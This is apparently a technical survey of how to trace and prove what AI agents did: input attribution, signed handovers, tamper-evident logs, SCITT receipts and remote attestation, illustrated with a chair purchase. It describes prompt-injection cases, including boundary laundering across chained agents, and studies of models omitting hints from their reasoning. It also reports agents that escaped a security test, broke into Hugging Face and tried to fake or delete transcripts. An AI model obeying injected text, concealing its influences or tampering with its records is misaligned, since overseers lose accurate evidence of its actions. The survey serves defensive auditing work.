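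No labelling scheme settles what should happen when a user tells an agent to follow a document's instructions. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a user told an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a loop that carried out whatever tool call the file requested, and an attack succeeded. Similarly, if a manager tells an agent to "order whatever is on the list facilities sent", the list is both untrusted text and her instruction, so someone has to decide in advance how far it may direct the agent.

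### Labels that disappear between agents

Labels protect the chain only if every handover preserves them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database entry contained a hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the entry as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instruction and sent the e-mail. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

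The remedy is to give each message two parts. The purchasing agent could tell the ordering agent "Order ten of the attached item" and pass the chair's name separately, with its label. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of five models, with 949 attacked cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with the two-part messages. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small because the benchmark's attacks seldom crossed a boundary in the right way, which a determined attacker would try to do. The two-part messages lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

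### Estimating which passages mattered

Most agents don't work this way, and their investigators have only a long context and a suspicious output. They can rerun the model with some passages missing and see whether its answer changes. If O is the output, I the instruction and T the full set of passages, two simple scores for passage i are:

- alone(i) = p(O | I, passage i)
- left out(i) = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without passage i)

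Here p is the probability that the model produces O from the given text. Both scores can miss a cause. Suppose Harbour's page falsely claims that only the Regent has a safety certificate, and a company memo requires certified chairs. Neither passage alone would lead the model to the Regent, so the first score is low for both. If the false claim appears on two pages, removing one changes little, so the second score is low.

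Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with both cases by adding a passage to many different combinations of the others and averaging the change in probability. The method is slow for long contexts. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up by testing passages in groups. To find the five most influential passages out of 200, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores them, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group contains one passage. It also averages only the largest changes for each group, because a passage may matter only when a particular other passage is present.

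To measure accuracy, the researchers planted text at five random places in long documents, instructing the model to give a wrong answer, and divided each document into 100-word passages. In the table, precision is the share of passages picked by a method that contained planted text. Recall is the share of passages containing planted text that the method picked. The ranges cover three sets of documents, all tested with the small open model Llama 3.1-8B.

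| Method | Precision | Recall | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98% | 77–83% | 4–5 |
| Shapley values | 68–79% | 55–63% | 418–1,043 |
| Leaving one passage out | 17–21% | 13–18% | 182–464 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21–25% | 16–22% | 2–3 |

TracLLM accurately traces planted commands, but testing each passage alone is almost as accurate and roughly a hundred times faster. A planted command works by itself, so tracing it doesn't require TracLLM's ability to find passages that act together. When the researchers planted false facts in a question-answering system, TracLLM found 79–89% of them and the quicker method found 76–87%. An investigator could sensibly run the quicker method first and keep TracLLM for cases that remain unexplained.

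Wang and colleagues also prove that TracLLM with Shapley values will find the responsible passages if the output appears exactly when all of them are present, or exactly when at least one is. The proof requires the investigator to ask for at least as many passages as there are causes. A purchase may fit neither pattern. For example, Harbour's claim might raise the chance that the model chooses the Regent from 40% to 70%, so the model could have chosen it without the claim.

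There are other reasons not to treat the result as proof. The method always returns the number of passages requested, even if the real cause was the model's training. It measures how the model behaves on altered inputs, which is only indirect evidence about the original run. The investigator needs the full original context and the same model, which its developer may have retired. If the developer doesn't reveal probabilities, the investigator has to compare the wording of outputs instead. A high score for Harbour's page is a good reason to examine it. If removing the page changes the purchase in repeated runs, that is strong evidence that the page influenced the purchase, but not that Harbour meant to deceive anyone.

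### Asking the model why

Asking the agent why it bought the Regent, or reading the reasoning it wrote before deciding, is no substitute for tracing its inputs. Both the answer and the reasoning are outputs of the same model, which may leave out what influenced it or give a reason that played no part. The same limit applies when Souza and colleagues retrieve a model's response to learn the reasoning behind a printing decision, though the response is still worth keeping.

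The citation results in the table are a reason to be cautious about a model's own account of its sources. When asked which passages supported its answer, the model named at most 22% of the planted passages. It did better with planted false facts, finding 62–74%, perhaps because those passages openly stated the answer. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker can plant instructions that make the model cite the wrong text.

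A model's written reasoning can also leave out inputs that shaped its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor can't tell from the reasoning alone whether something is missing. If the agent writes that it chose the Regent for its lumbar support, the auditor should treat that as a hypothesis and test it by removing the passage about lumbar support and running the agent again.

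### Signing the text before and after each change

When several programs handle an instruction, an investigator may first need to know which one introduced an error. Krishnan and colleagues address this with their intent chain, described in a March 2026 draft that expires on 19 September. Each agent or filter that handles a text hashes what it received and what it produced, then signs a record of both hashes. These records show how the content changed at each step, whereas derived prompts, which agents also sign, show who passed on an instruction.

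```
Step                Type               Input     Output
Search agent        cannot recompute   1a7c...   2b90...
AI content filter   cannot recompute   2b90...   3c4e...
Quantity limiter    can recompute      3c4e...   4d18...
Ordering agent      cannot recompute   4d18...   5e63...
```

Each output hash must equal the next input hash. If they differ, something changed the text between the two steps without recording it.

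The quantity limiter follows a fixed rule, such as "reduce any quantity above ten to ten", and its record includes a hash of that rule. An auditor with the rule and the saved input can run it again. If the search agent proposed 12 chairs and the limiter passed on 12, the auditor will get 10 and know that the limiter didn't behave as recorded. She can't check the search agent this way, because a language model may give a different answer to the same input. The agent's signature is still evidence of which text it received and which it produced. If it later turns out that the search agent introduced the false safety claim, its operator can't plausibly blame the filter. But the records don't show why the agent introduced it. The auditor also needs copies of the texts, since the chain stores only hashes.

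The rule that adjacent hashes must match also fits language models poorly. The ordering agent reads its system prompt and memory along with the previous step's output. If its input hash covers everything it read, that hash won't match the previous step's output hash. If the input hash covers only the previous output, the two hashes match, but the record omits the note about mesh backs. The draft needs separate hashes for the other inputs, and even then an auditor would know only that the agent read the note.

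### Credentials attached to finished files

An agent may also produce a file that leaves the company's systems, such as a picture of the new office made from Harbour's product photo. Content Credentials can keep the file's history attached to it. The technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. Software attaches a manifest to the file, which is a signed set of statements about which program made the file and what the program did, including whether it used AI. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, so a reader's software can detect if someone edited the picture but left the old manifest in place.

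The manifest can list ingredients, the earlier files that went into this one. Harbour's photo would be an ingredient, and if it has its own manifest, a reader can follow the history back to the photographer's camera. The standard distinguishes between a file that someone edited, a file placed inside another and a file given to a process such as an AI model. For an AI-generated picture, the last category has the same problem as the chair decision, because it shows that the model received the photo but not how much the photo shaped the result. The list also includes only the ingredients that the signing software records.

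The manifest is usually stored in the picture's metadata, which is easy to lose. Many websites and messaging apps remove metadata when they compress an upload, and a screenshot never copies it. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show whether AI made the picture or somebody tampered with it. A publisher can keep a copy of the manifest and either put an invisible watermark in the picture or compute a fingerprint of its appearance, so that software can find the copy. This works only if the publisher does it before the manifest is lost and the watermark or fingerprint survives later editing. A dishonest person can also remove the original manifest and sign a new one that leaves out Harbour's photo.

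## Logs that show when they have been altered

An investigator can trace the Regent chairs back to a supplier's page only if the log still holds what the software first wrote. The procurement service keeps that log, and after an expensive mistake it may have the most reason to conceal what happened.

Suppose the log of the chair order is a hash chain with four entries. The hashes are again invented and cut short.

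```
Entry                                            Hash
1  Manager orders up to 10 chairs, max $200 each  3b1f...
2  Manager cuts the number to 6                   8e02...
3  Agent orders 10 Regent chairs at $195          c47a...
4  Card payment of $1,950                         51d9...
```

The agent missed the correction, so the company has paid for four extra chairs. An employee of the service then changes "6" to "10" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's hash now gets a0b6... instead of the stored 8e02.... If the employee also replaces the stored hash, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the software computed that entry's hash, c47a..., from entry 2's original hash.

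The service can avoid all this by deleting entry 2 and recomputing everything after it:

```
1  Manager orders up to 10 chairs, max $200 each  3b1f...
2  Agent orders 10 Regent chairs at $195          92d3...
3  Card payment of $1,950                         0e6c...
```

Every link in the shorter chain is valid. Computing a hash requires no secret, and signatures on the entries wouldn't help if the service holds the signing key. Only someone who wrote down "four entries, latest hash 51d9..." can tell that anything is missing.

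Brian Kuan warns in the documentation for *halo-record*, his open-source recorder for agents, that an operator can "delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", so a chain that the operator holds alone can't show that the log is complete. He also claims that such a chain proves nobody edited or reordered the entries. This is too strong, because the operator could edit an entry and re-seal the chain in the same way. Readers raised this objection when Kuan presented the software on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, and he agreed in the thread (*Show HN*) that the protection comes from publishing hashes outside the operator's control.

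### Checking a large log with a few hashes

With a plain hash chain, someone who kept an old hash has to go through the chain to check it. A Merkle tree makes the check much cheaper. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, covers the whole log. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
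          h1-4                h5-8
         /    \              /    \
      h1-2    h3-4        h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the manager's correction is entry 2, the service supplies h1, h3-4 and h5-8. The auditor hashes the correction to get h2 and combines it with h1 to get h1-2. She combines that with h3-4, then with h5-8, and compares the result with the root she already has. The proof takes three hashes for a log of 8 entries, and each doubling of the log adds one, so a log of 1,048,576 entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

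A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still begins with the shorter one. Suppose the manager's company saved the root, h1-4, when the log had four entries. The service now presents a root for eight entries and supplies h5-8. If h1-4 and h5-8 combine to give the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. If the company had saved its root at six entries, the proof would need three hashes: h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The company would use the first two to recompute its saved root and all three to compute the new one.

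If the service has deleted the correction, it can't produce a valid consistency proof, because any tree without that entry has a different hash over its first four entries.

### Witnesses and conflicting histories

All these checks need a root that the service can't replace, so a log needs a witness. When the service sends a new root, the witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the root the witness already holds, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. The witness never has to see what the manager ordered.

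A witness for halo-record stores only a count of the records and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the vendor gives the customer no assurance. The argument is sound, but Kuan has a commercial interest in it because he hopes to fund the project by selling an independent witness service. He says the project's current users are mostly engineers and security researchers who are trying it out.

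A witness can detect changes only to entries covered by a root it has already received. If the service sends a root every midnight, it can rewrite Tuesday's entries undetected until the end of Tuesday. The company can tell if the service skips a night, provided the two agreed on a schedule.

The service can also get a trusted timestamp for each root. But an authority that only adds timestamps doesn't compare one root with the next, so the service could get timestamps for two versions of the log at noon and later produce whichever suited it.

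The service could keep two versions of the log, showing the manager's company one that contains her correction and an auditor one that doesn't. Each version would pass every internal check. Security engineers call this equivocation, and readers can detect it by comparing roots. If the service signed different roots for the same number of entries, the signatures prove that it kept two histories. If the versions differ in length, readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the service can't supply. Few customers would think to compare roots with an auditor they have never met, so witnesses do this for them. If readers accept only roots that several independent witnesses have signed, the service can't maintain two histories without the help of dishonest witnesses.

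### How web browsers made logging compulsory

Certificate Transparency has used this method on the web for more than a decade. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate from a certificate authority. In 2011, intruders at a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and browsers accepted them. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

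The system works because the major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging, so an authority that skips the log issues unusable certificates. Domain owners also know which certificates they ordered, so they can recognise a false one.

A procurement service faces no such pressure, because its agent can buy chairs whether or not anyone logs the purchase. A supplier could create the same pressure by refusing orders that lack proof of logging, but it would lose sales.

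### SCITT and its receipts

In March 2026, the IETF published a standard that extends the idea from certificates to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe the architecture, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). They wrote it for software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components, but the format doesn't depend on the subject. The chair order could go through it as follows:

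1. The procurement service, as the issuer, writes that its agent ordered ten Regent chairs and signs this. The result is a *signed statement*.
2. It sends the statement to a *transparency service*, which runs the log.
3. The transparency service verifies the signature and applies its *registration policy*. The policy might, for example, require every purchase to name the request behind it.
4. The transparency service adds the statement to its log and returns a *receipt*, which is a signed inclusion proof.

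Anyone who trusts the transparency service's key can check the receipt offline. A sample receipt in the standard uses three hashes to prove that one statement is in a tree of eight. The registration policy is also an entry in the log, so an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day. If the order is confidential, the procurement service can register only its hash.

A receipt proves that the issuer made a statement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can make false statements and can register some statements while withholding others. To counter withholding, they propose the same remedy browsers use, which is for recipients to reject statements that have no receipt. This could work for a purchase order, because the procurement service wants the supplier to accept it, but it does nothing for the manager's correction, because the service loses nothing if that entry never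 reaches the log.

### A receipt for each action

Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, proposes how to apply SCITT to agents. The profile is an individual draft from June that expires on 25 December 2026. The agent's software would sign a statement for each action. A shortened one for entry 3 might look like this:

```
"agent":  { "id": "ordering-agent", "principal": "HUMAN" },
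"action": { "id": "place-order", "riskClass": "MEDIUM",
            "paramsHash": "hmac-sha256:e81b..." },
"governance": { "verdict": "PERMIT", "ruleId": "furniture-01",
                "approval": null },
"chain":  { "seq": 2, "prevHash": "sha256:8e02...",
            "hash": "sha256:c47a..." }
```

The sequence numbers start at zero, so the third entry is number 2. The statement contains a hash of the order's details instead of the details themselves. As with AP2's supplier list, a reader could guess a small number from its plain hash, so Toraman allows issuers to mix in a secret key.

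The principal field holds only a category, such as human or service, although the abstract describes a record of "for which principal" the agent acted. A manager's name would appear only if she had approved the particular action. The signer chooses the agent's name, so an auditor needs a separate list of which keys belong to which agents to check it.

Toraman notes that an issuer's signed chain can't show whether a second, conflicting chain exists, and relies on registration to expose one. But the profile's registration policy requires the transparency service to check only the signature and the header format, so the service could accept two different statements that are both number 2 in the same chain. Somebody still has to read every entry for that chain and notice the duplicate.

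The draft forbids users of the profile from claiming that a receipt shows the recorded inputs were true or complete, that the agent was right, or that nothing happened outside the recorded system. Toraman's own software isn't finished and still labels its signatures with an identifier that the draft tells verifiers to reject.

### What tamper evidence costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured each layer of protection separately. Its recorder writes every action as an entry with eight fields, including what the model proposed, which rule applied, who approved it and what changed. The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a Merkle tree. It then hashes each tree's root together with the previous result and publishes the new hash on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single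 party can easily rewrite it. Publishing a hash this way is called anchoring.

They timed the recorder on 10,000 simulated actions. To test for tampering, they made each kind of change at ten positions in a log.

| Configuration | Median time per entry (millionths of a second) | Bytes per entry | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Second history detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
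| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight-field entries | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchoring | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each entry in the full system of Bindschaedler and colleagues takes about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes in total. They say the system "adds" these amounts, but the increase over the plain log is about 27 millionths of a second and 240 bytes, of which the eight fields account for 204 bytes. Even the total time is negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to answer. The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 thousandths of a second or more because the software was closing a group and signing its anchor, which a production system could do in the background.

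The hash chain missed changes to the final entry because no later hash could expose them. In the edit and deletion tests, the attacker left the other hashes unchanged. The last column matters most in a dispute with the operator, because a service could delete the manager's correction and recompute every hash. That would create a second history, which only the anchored version detected.

The eight fields also made entries easier to find. A text search of the plain log for one safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct entry. The researchers planted the incidents and chose the questions, so the advantage may be smaller in real investigations.

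*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a similar design, but it is a position paper and reports no measurements of speed, storage or tamper detection. It is most useful for explaining what an anchor can't prove. Like a trusted timestamp, an anchor shows only the latest time a record could have been created. If several agents submit records at once, the order of those records on the blockchain may depend on fees and network delays, so the recorder has to number the events itself. Brömme also recommends anchoring important actions such as payments immediately and routine messages in periodic batches.

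### A blockchain or an independent witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 transactions on a test network to measure the computing work that anchoring requires. They then estimated the cost of anchoring 100,000 entries on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and on a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors at one entry per second | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
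|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These estimates assume certain fees and a certain price for Ethereum's currency, both of which fluctuate. But at a few dollars per 100,000 entries, cost isn't a serious objection to the cheaper network.

The researchers argue that only a blockchain frees the parties from having to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They compared it with transparency logs and timestamping authorities in theory but tested only their own system. Some agreement is still necessary, because a reader has to know which blockchain account belongs to the procurement service, and under their design the service announces this separately. If the service named one account to the manager's company and another to the auditor, the blockchain would permanently anchor two histories.

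An independent witness is simpler than a blockchain for the chair order, because the company and the procurement service sign a contract before the first purchase and can name a witness in it. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be the better choice when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is more useful when agents acting for strangers deal with each other and a dispute follows. Blockchains are also available today, whereas one Hacker News reader thought halo-record's main difficulty was that no well-known organisation runs a witness for it.

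A witness or a blockchain might not keep the log's entries. If the procurement service destroys its log, the surviving root proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover the entries. The manager's company should therefore keep its own copies of any entries it may need.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Suppose the agent buys four more chairs through a website that the recorder doesn't cover. No tree, witness or blockchain can reveal the missing entry, because no entry was ever created to hash. The service could also write "manager approved 10 chairs" when she approved six, and the log would protect that false entry from alteration just as it protects the true ones.

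To detect a missing record, an auditor has to know which records should exist. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding in advance which records each situation requires. If the company's software refuses the chair order for lack of budget, the log should contain the request, the proposed purchase, the decision and the refusal, but no payment record is required. If the agent sends the order, a record of the result is required by a set deadline, even if the result is still unknown.

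An auditor then concludes that the records are complete within the agreed scope, that they are incomplete, or that she can't tell. She can call a payment record missing only if she has good reason to believe she has checked everywhere it could be. She also can't infer from its absence that the company refused the order, because an operator could then make any purchase look like a refusal by deleting the payment record. If the record turns up late, her account becomes complete, but the missed deadline stays in her report. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, illustrate the method with invented cases and haven't tested it in a real audit.

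*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a more mechanical test, which defines a set of things the agent can change and compares their state before and after a run. Every change must match a log entry for an approved and executed action, and every such entry must match a change. For example, a run fails the test if the agent made a purchase that isn't in the log, or if the log records a purchase that didn't happen.

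The comparison covers the type of action and its target but not the details, so an entry for 10 chairs could match an order for 40 from the same supplier. It also misses changes outside the chosen set, and the software that runs the agent both writes the log and reports the changes. Comparing the log with the company's bank statement and delivery notes would be a stronger test, because the procurement service doesn't control them.

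### Who should write the record

An agent's record of its own actions is the easiest to obtain but the least reliable, because whoever hijacks the agent also controls the record. Agents can also tamper with evidence without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Brömme, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts, and had a few limited successes in faking tool calls.

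The software around the agent is a better recorder, since it carries out the calls the model requests. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), this software creates a receipt for each tool call using a secret key that the model never sees. If the model claims to have checked Harbour's stock without doing so, it can't point to a valid receipt. But the operator holds the key and can create a receipt for anything. An outsider would need the same key to check receipts, and could then forge them too.

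In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) moves the recording to a separate program that signs every request to an outside service and holds the keys in secure hardware. The program records refusals as well as permitted actions. Each signed request includes the latest hash of the log, so every service the agent contacts receives a hash against which the log can later be checked. The program also signs a regular "heartbeat" entry. If an administrator switches the program off, the log has a visible gap but no record of what happened during it. Ganesan hasn't built the full system.

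The third possible recorder is the service that receives the request, here Harbour. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service sign a receipt for each request, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a witnessed public log. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed credential that the agent presents to the service, so the agent can't substitute another key. If an agent ordered 40 chairs but reported 10, it couldn't alter Harbour's receipt.

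In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, and the signed receipt was 467 bytes. The timing excludes sending the receipt to a real public log. Persuading suppliers to take part is the harder problem, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The method also produces no receipt for anything the agent does without calling a participating service. A dishonest log could return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, each with a valid inclusion proof. To detect this, the owner would have to download the whole log or use several logs.

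| Recorder | What it can observe | Who could falsify the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | What it did, plus its own explanation | Anyone who controls the agent |
| Software around the agent | Every call that passes through it | The operator, or an intruder on its servers |
| The receiving service | Every request that reaches it | That service, possibly in league with the operator |

The receiving service is independent of the operator but not always neutral. Harbour, for example, earns more from a larger order. It could sign an accurate receipt for the sale even if it had planted the false safety claim about the Regent. The company should compare Harbour's receipt with the procurement service's log and the card statement, because a false version of the order would then have to match all three.

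### Writing the entry before the action

If a recorder writes only after an action, a crash or an attacker may stop it before it records anything. Databases have long dealt with crashes through write-ahead logging. The database records each change before making it, so that after a failure it can finish or undo the work.

Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026), in *LogAct*, apply this method to agents at Meta. For the chairs, it would work like this:

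1. The model proposes an order for ten Regent chairs, and the software writes this to the log as an intention.
2. Separate programs read the intention and write votes for or against it. One might compare the quantity with the manager's latest message.
3. Another program counts the votes and writes either "commit" or "abort".
4. The executor, the only program that can place orders, acts when it reads "commit". It then writes down the result.

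If the system fails after step 3, the log contains a commitment without a result, and an investigator knows to ask Harbour whether the order arrived. In tests on AgentDojo with one model, a pair of voters stopped every unwanted action and reduced completion of ordinary tasks by 3%. The attacks that still succeeded, 1.4% of the total, required no action. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* also records evidence before an action runs.

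The method prevents omissions only if the agent has no other way to act. If the agent has a saved password for a supplier's website, it can buy chairs there without writing an intention. The executor should therefore be the only program with access to the company's card and supplier accounts.

The operator runs the log, so it could still delete an intention after the purchase. To prevent that, the executor could wait to make the purchase until an outside witness has signed a root that covers the intention. Every purchase would then take slightly longer, and the agent couldn't buy anything while the witness was offline.

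## Proving which model and system prompt were running

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt that xAI's chatbot Grok used for replies on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", against company policy. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. In February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, the company had also blamed an unauthorised change.

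xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change. It also promised further checks on employees' edits and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) calls this the first time a frontier AI company had made such prompts public, but Anthropic had begun publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024.

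Publishing a prompt lets outsiders object to its wording, but doesn't prove that it is the one in use. The file on GitHub is a copy, and someone who can edit the live prompt can leave the copy unchanged. Grok's behaviour exposed the edit to its prompt, but behaviour is ambiguous evidence. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and the published prompts couldn't show whether the same edit was responsible. The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not clarified this.

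The procurement service could likewise publish a prompt telling its agent to choose the cheapest suitable chair, while running one that favours Harbour Office Supply. To catch this, the manager's company needs evidence about the running machine.

### Signed model files

A language model is stored as a set of large files containing its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, released version 1.0 of its Model Signing software, which hashes every file in a model and signs a manifest of the hashes. Developers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account such as an e-mail address and records it in a transparency log. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that the weights haven't changed since they were signed.

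This protects the model on its way from the developer to the operator's disk. The operator could still check the signature and later load a smaller, cheaper model. It could also load the signed files and quantise them, rounding each weight to fewer bits to save memory. The model in memory would then differ from the one the developer signed. Nelson's delegation receipt, which can include a commitment to a particular model, has the same limit because it records only which model should run.

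In an individual Internet-Draft, Sharif therefore separates signing the weights from verifying quantisation, attesting the deployed system and signing each output. A model that passes all of these checks may still have learned unwanted objectives in training, since an authentic file preserves those too.

### Hashing a prompt that changes every time

A fixed prompt is easy to hash. If xAI's software had sent a witness the hash of every prompt it loaded, a new hash would have appeared at 3:15, and anyone could have seen that it matched no approved version, even if xAI kept the prompt itself secret.

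But many agents assemble their prompts afresh for each request, from a template like this:

```
You buy office furniture for {company}. Today is {date}.
Use only these suppliers: {supplier_list}
Notes from earlier sessions: {memory}
Relevant documents: {retrieved_text}
```

The date, notes and documents keep changing, so no published hash of the complete prompt would match for long. The software can instead hash each part separately, as well as the finished prompt:

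```
template          7d20...   matches the published version
supplier_list     b81c...   matches the list the company approved
memory            04fe...   changes, so the log keeps the text
retrieved_text    e39a...   changes, so the log keeps the text
complete prompt   5c17...   covers everything sent to the model
```

An auditor who has all the parts and the program that joins them can rebuild the complete prompt and check the last hash. She can compare the template and supplier list with approved versions, but she has to read the notes and documents. A false statement that the office has approved prices up to $290 would be in the notes or documents, so a company that hashes only the template would miss it.

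As with Nelson's check on current instructions, the operator's own software could hash the approved template and send the model a different one. To rule this out, the company needs evidence from a source the operator can't easily tamper with, such as the processor.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. AMD's version, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) explains, keeps out even the cloud provider's administrators. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running in such an environment. For the chair order, it could work as follows:

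1. The procurement service gives an outside reviewer the program that runs its agent. The reviewer reads it, builds it and publishes its hash, along with the hashes of the approved model and prompt template. These are the reference values.
2. The manager's company sends the service's server a fresh random number.
3. The processor has already hashed the program when it started in the protected environment. This hash is called the measurement. The program has in turn hashed the model and the template as it loaded them.
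4. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the program's own hashes, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
5. The company checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, confirms that the random number is the one it sent and compares the hashes with the reference values.
6. If everything matches, the company sends the order over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment. The signed report contains the public key for this connection.

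The random number stops the service from replaying an old clean report. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination*, a specification for agents that deal with each other, includes one in its opening challenge for the same reason. Step 6 prevents the service from attesting one server and answering from another.

The processor measures a program, not the model or the prompt, so the evidence about the prompt is reliable only if that program hashes exactly what it passes to the model. Somebody has to read the code in step 1 to check that it does. AI models also run mostly on separate graphics chips (GPUs), which need their own attestation.

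A slide presentation by DigiCert, a security company, gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A regulator compares the model hash in the attestation with the hash of the version it cleared, to check that the hospital runs only that version.

An attestation result can also go out of date. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, warns in its *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* that most attestation checks a system only at boot. If a server accepts new prompts while running, someone could change the prompt after boot without changing the boot measurement. To reveal the change, the program would have to add the hash of each new prompt to its reports, and the customer would have to keep requesting them. The framework's public review draft (MITRE, 2026) divides the evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the application as installed, and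 its behaviour while running. An edit to a live prompt would probably show up only in the third.

### What a TRACE record contains

Vendors have developed their own formats for this evidence, so their records are hard to compare. In June 2026, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute and OPAQUE, which sells software for protected environments, introduced a common format they had developed, called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would take over governing it.

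A TRACE record is a single signed file. The sample in the documentation for *TRACE v0.1* has these main fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of processor, the measurement and a link for checking it |
| Policy | Hash of the rules in force, and whether the software enforced them |
| Data class | How sensitive the data were, for example "confidential" |
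| Tool transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their record |
| Build provenance | Which service built the software, and a hash of the result |
| Appraisal | The verdict of whoever checked the hardware's report |
| Transparency | Link to an entry in an append-only registry |

The sample has no field for the system prompt. An operator could include the prompt in the rules or the measured software, whose hashes are in the record, but a reader would need to know that the operator had done this. If the prompt is in neither, a Grok-style edit to it could leave every field in the table unchanged except the tool transcript and the registry link.

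The sample's model field names a Claude model, which customers normally use over the internet without receiving its weights. A customer's server can't hash weights it doesn't have, so the hash would have to come from Anthropic or whoever runs the model. The sample also contains only a hash of the tool transcript, so an investigator needs the full transcript to find out whether the agent ordered 10 chairs or 40.

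As Mboizi (2026) points out in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, a record can show that a particular workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. TRACE doesn't record the model's internal reasoning either. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, therefore claims too much when he says of AI agents, in the company's announcement, that "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did" (OPAQUE, 2026).

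The TRACE software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download such packages repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to how many companies use it. The June version was a developer preview whose format could still change.

### When the operator can open the machine

TRACE doesn't protect the hardware against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Flaws in the processor's firmware can also undermine the protection. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, so a verifier should reject reports from machines without those updates.

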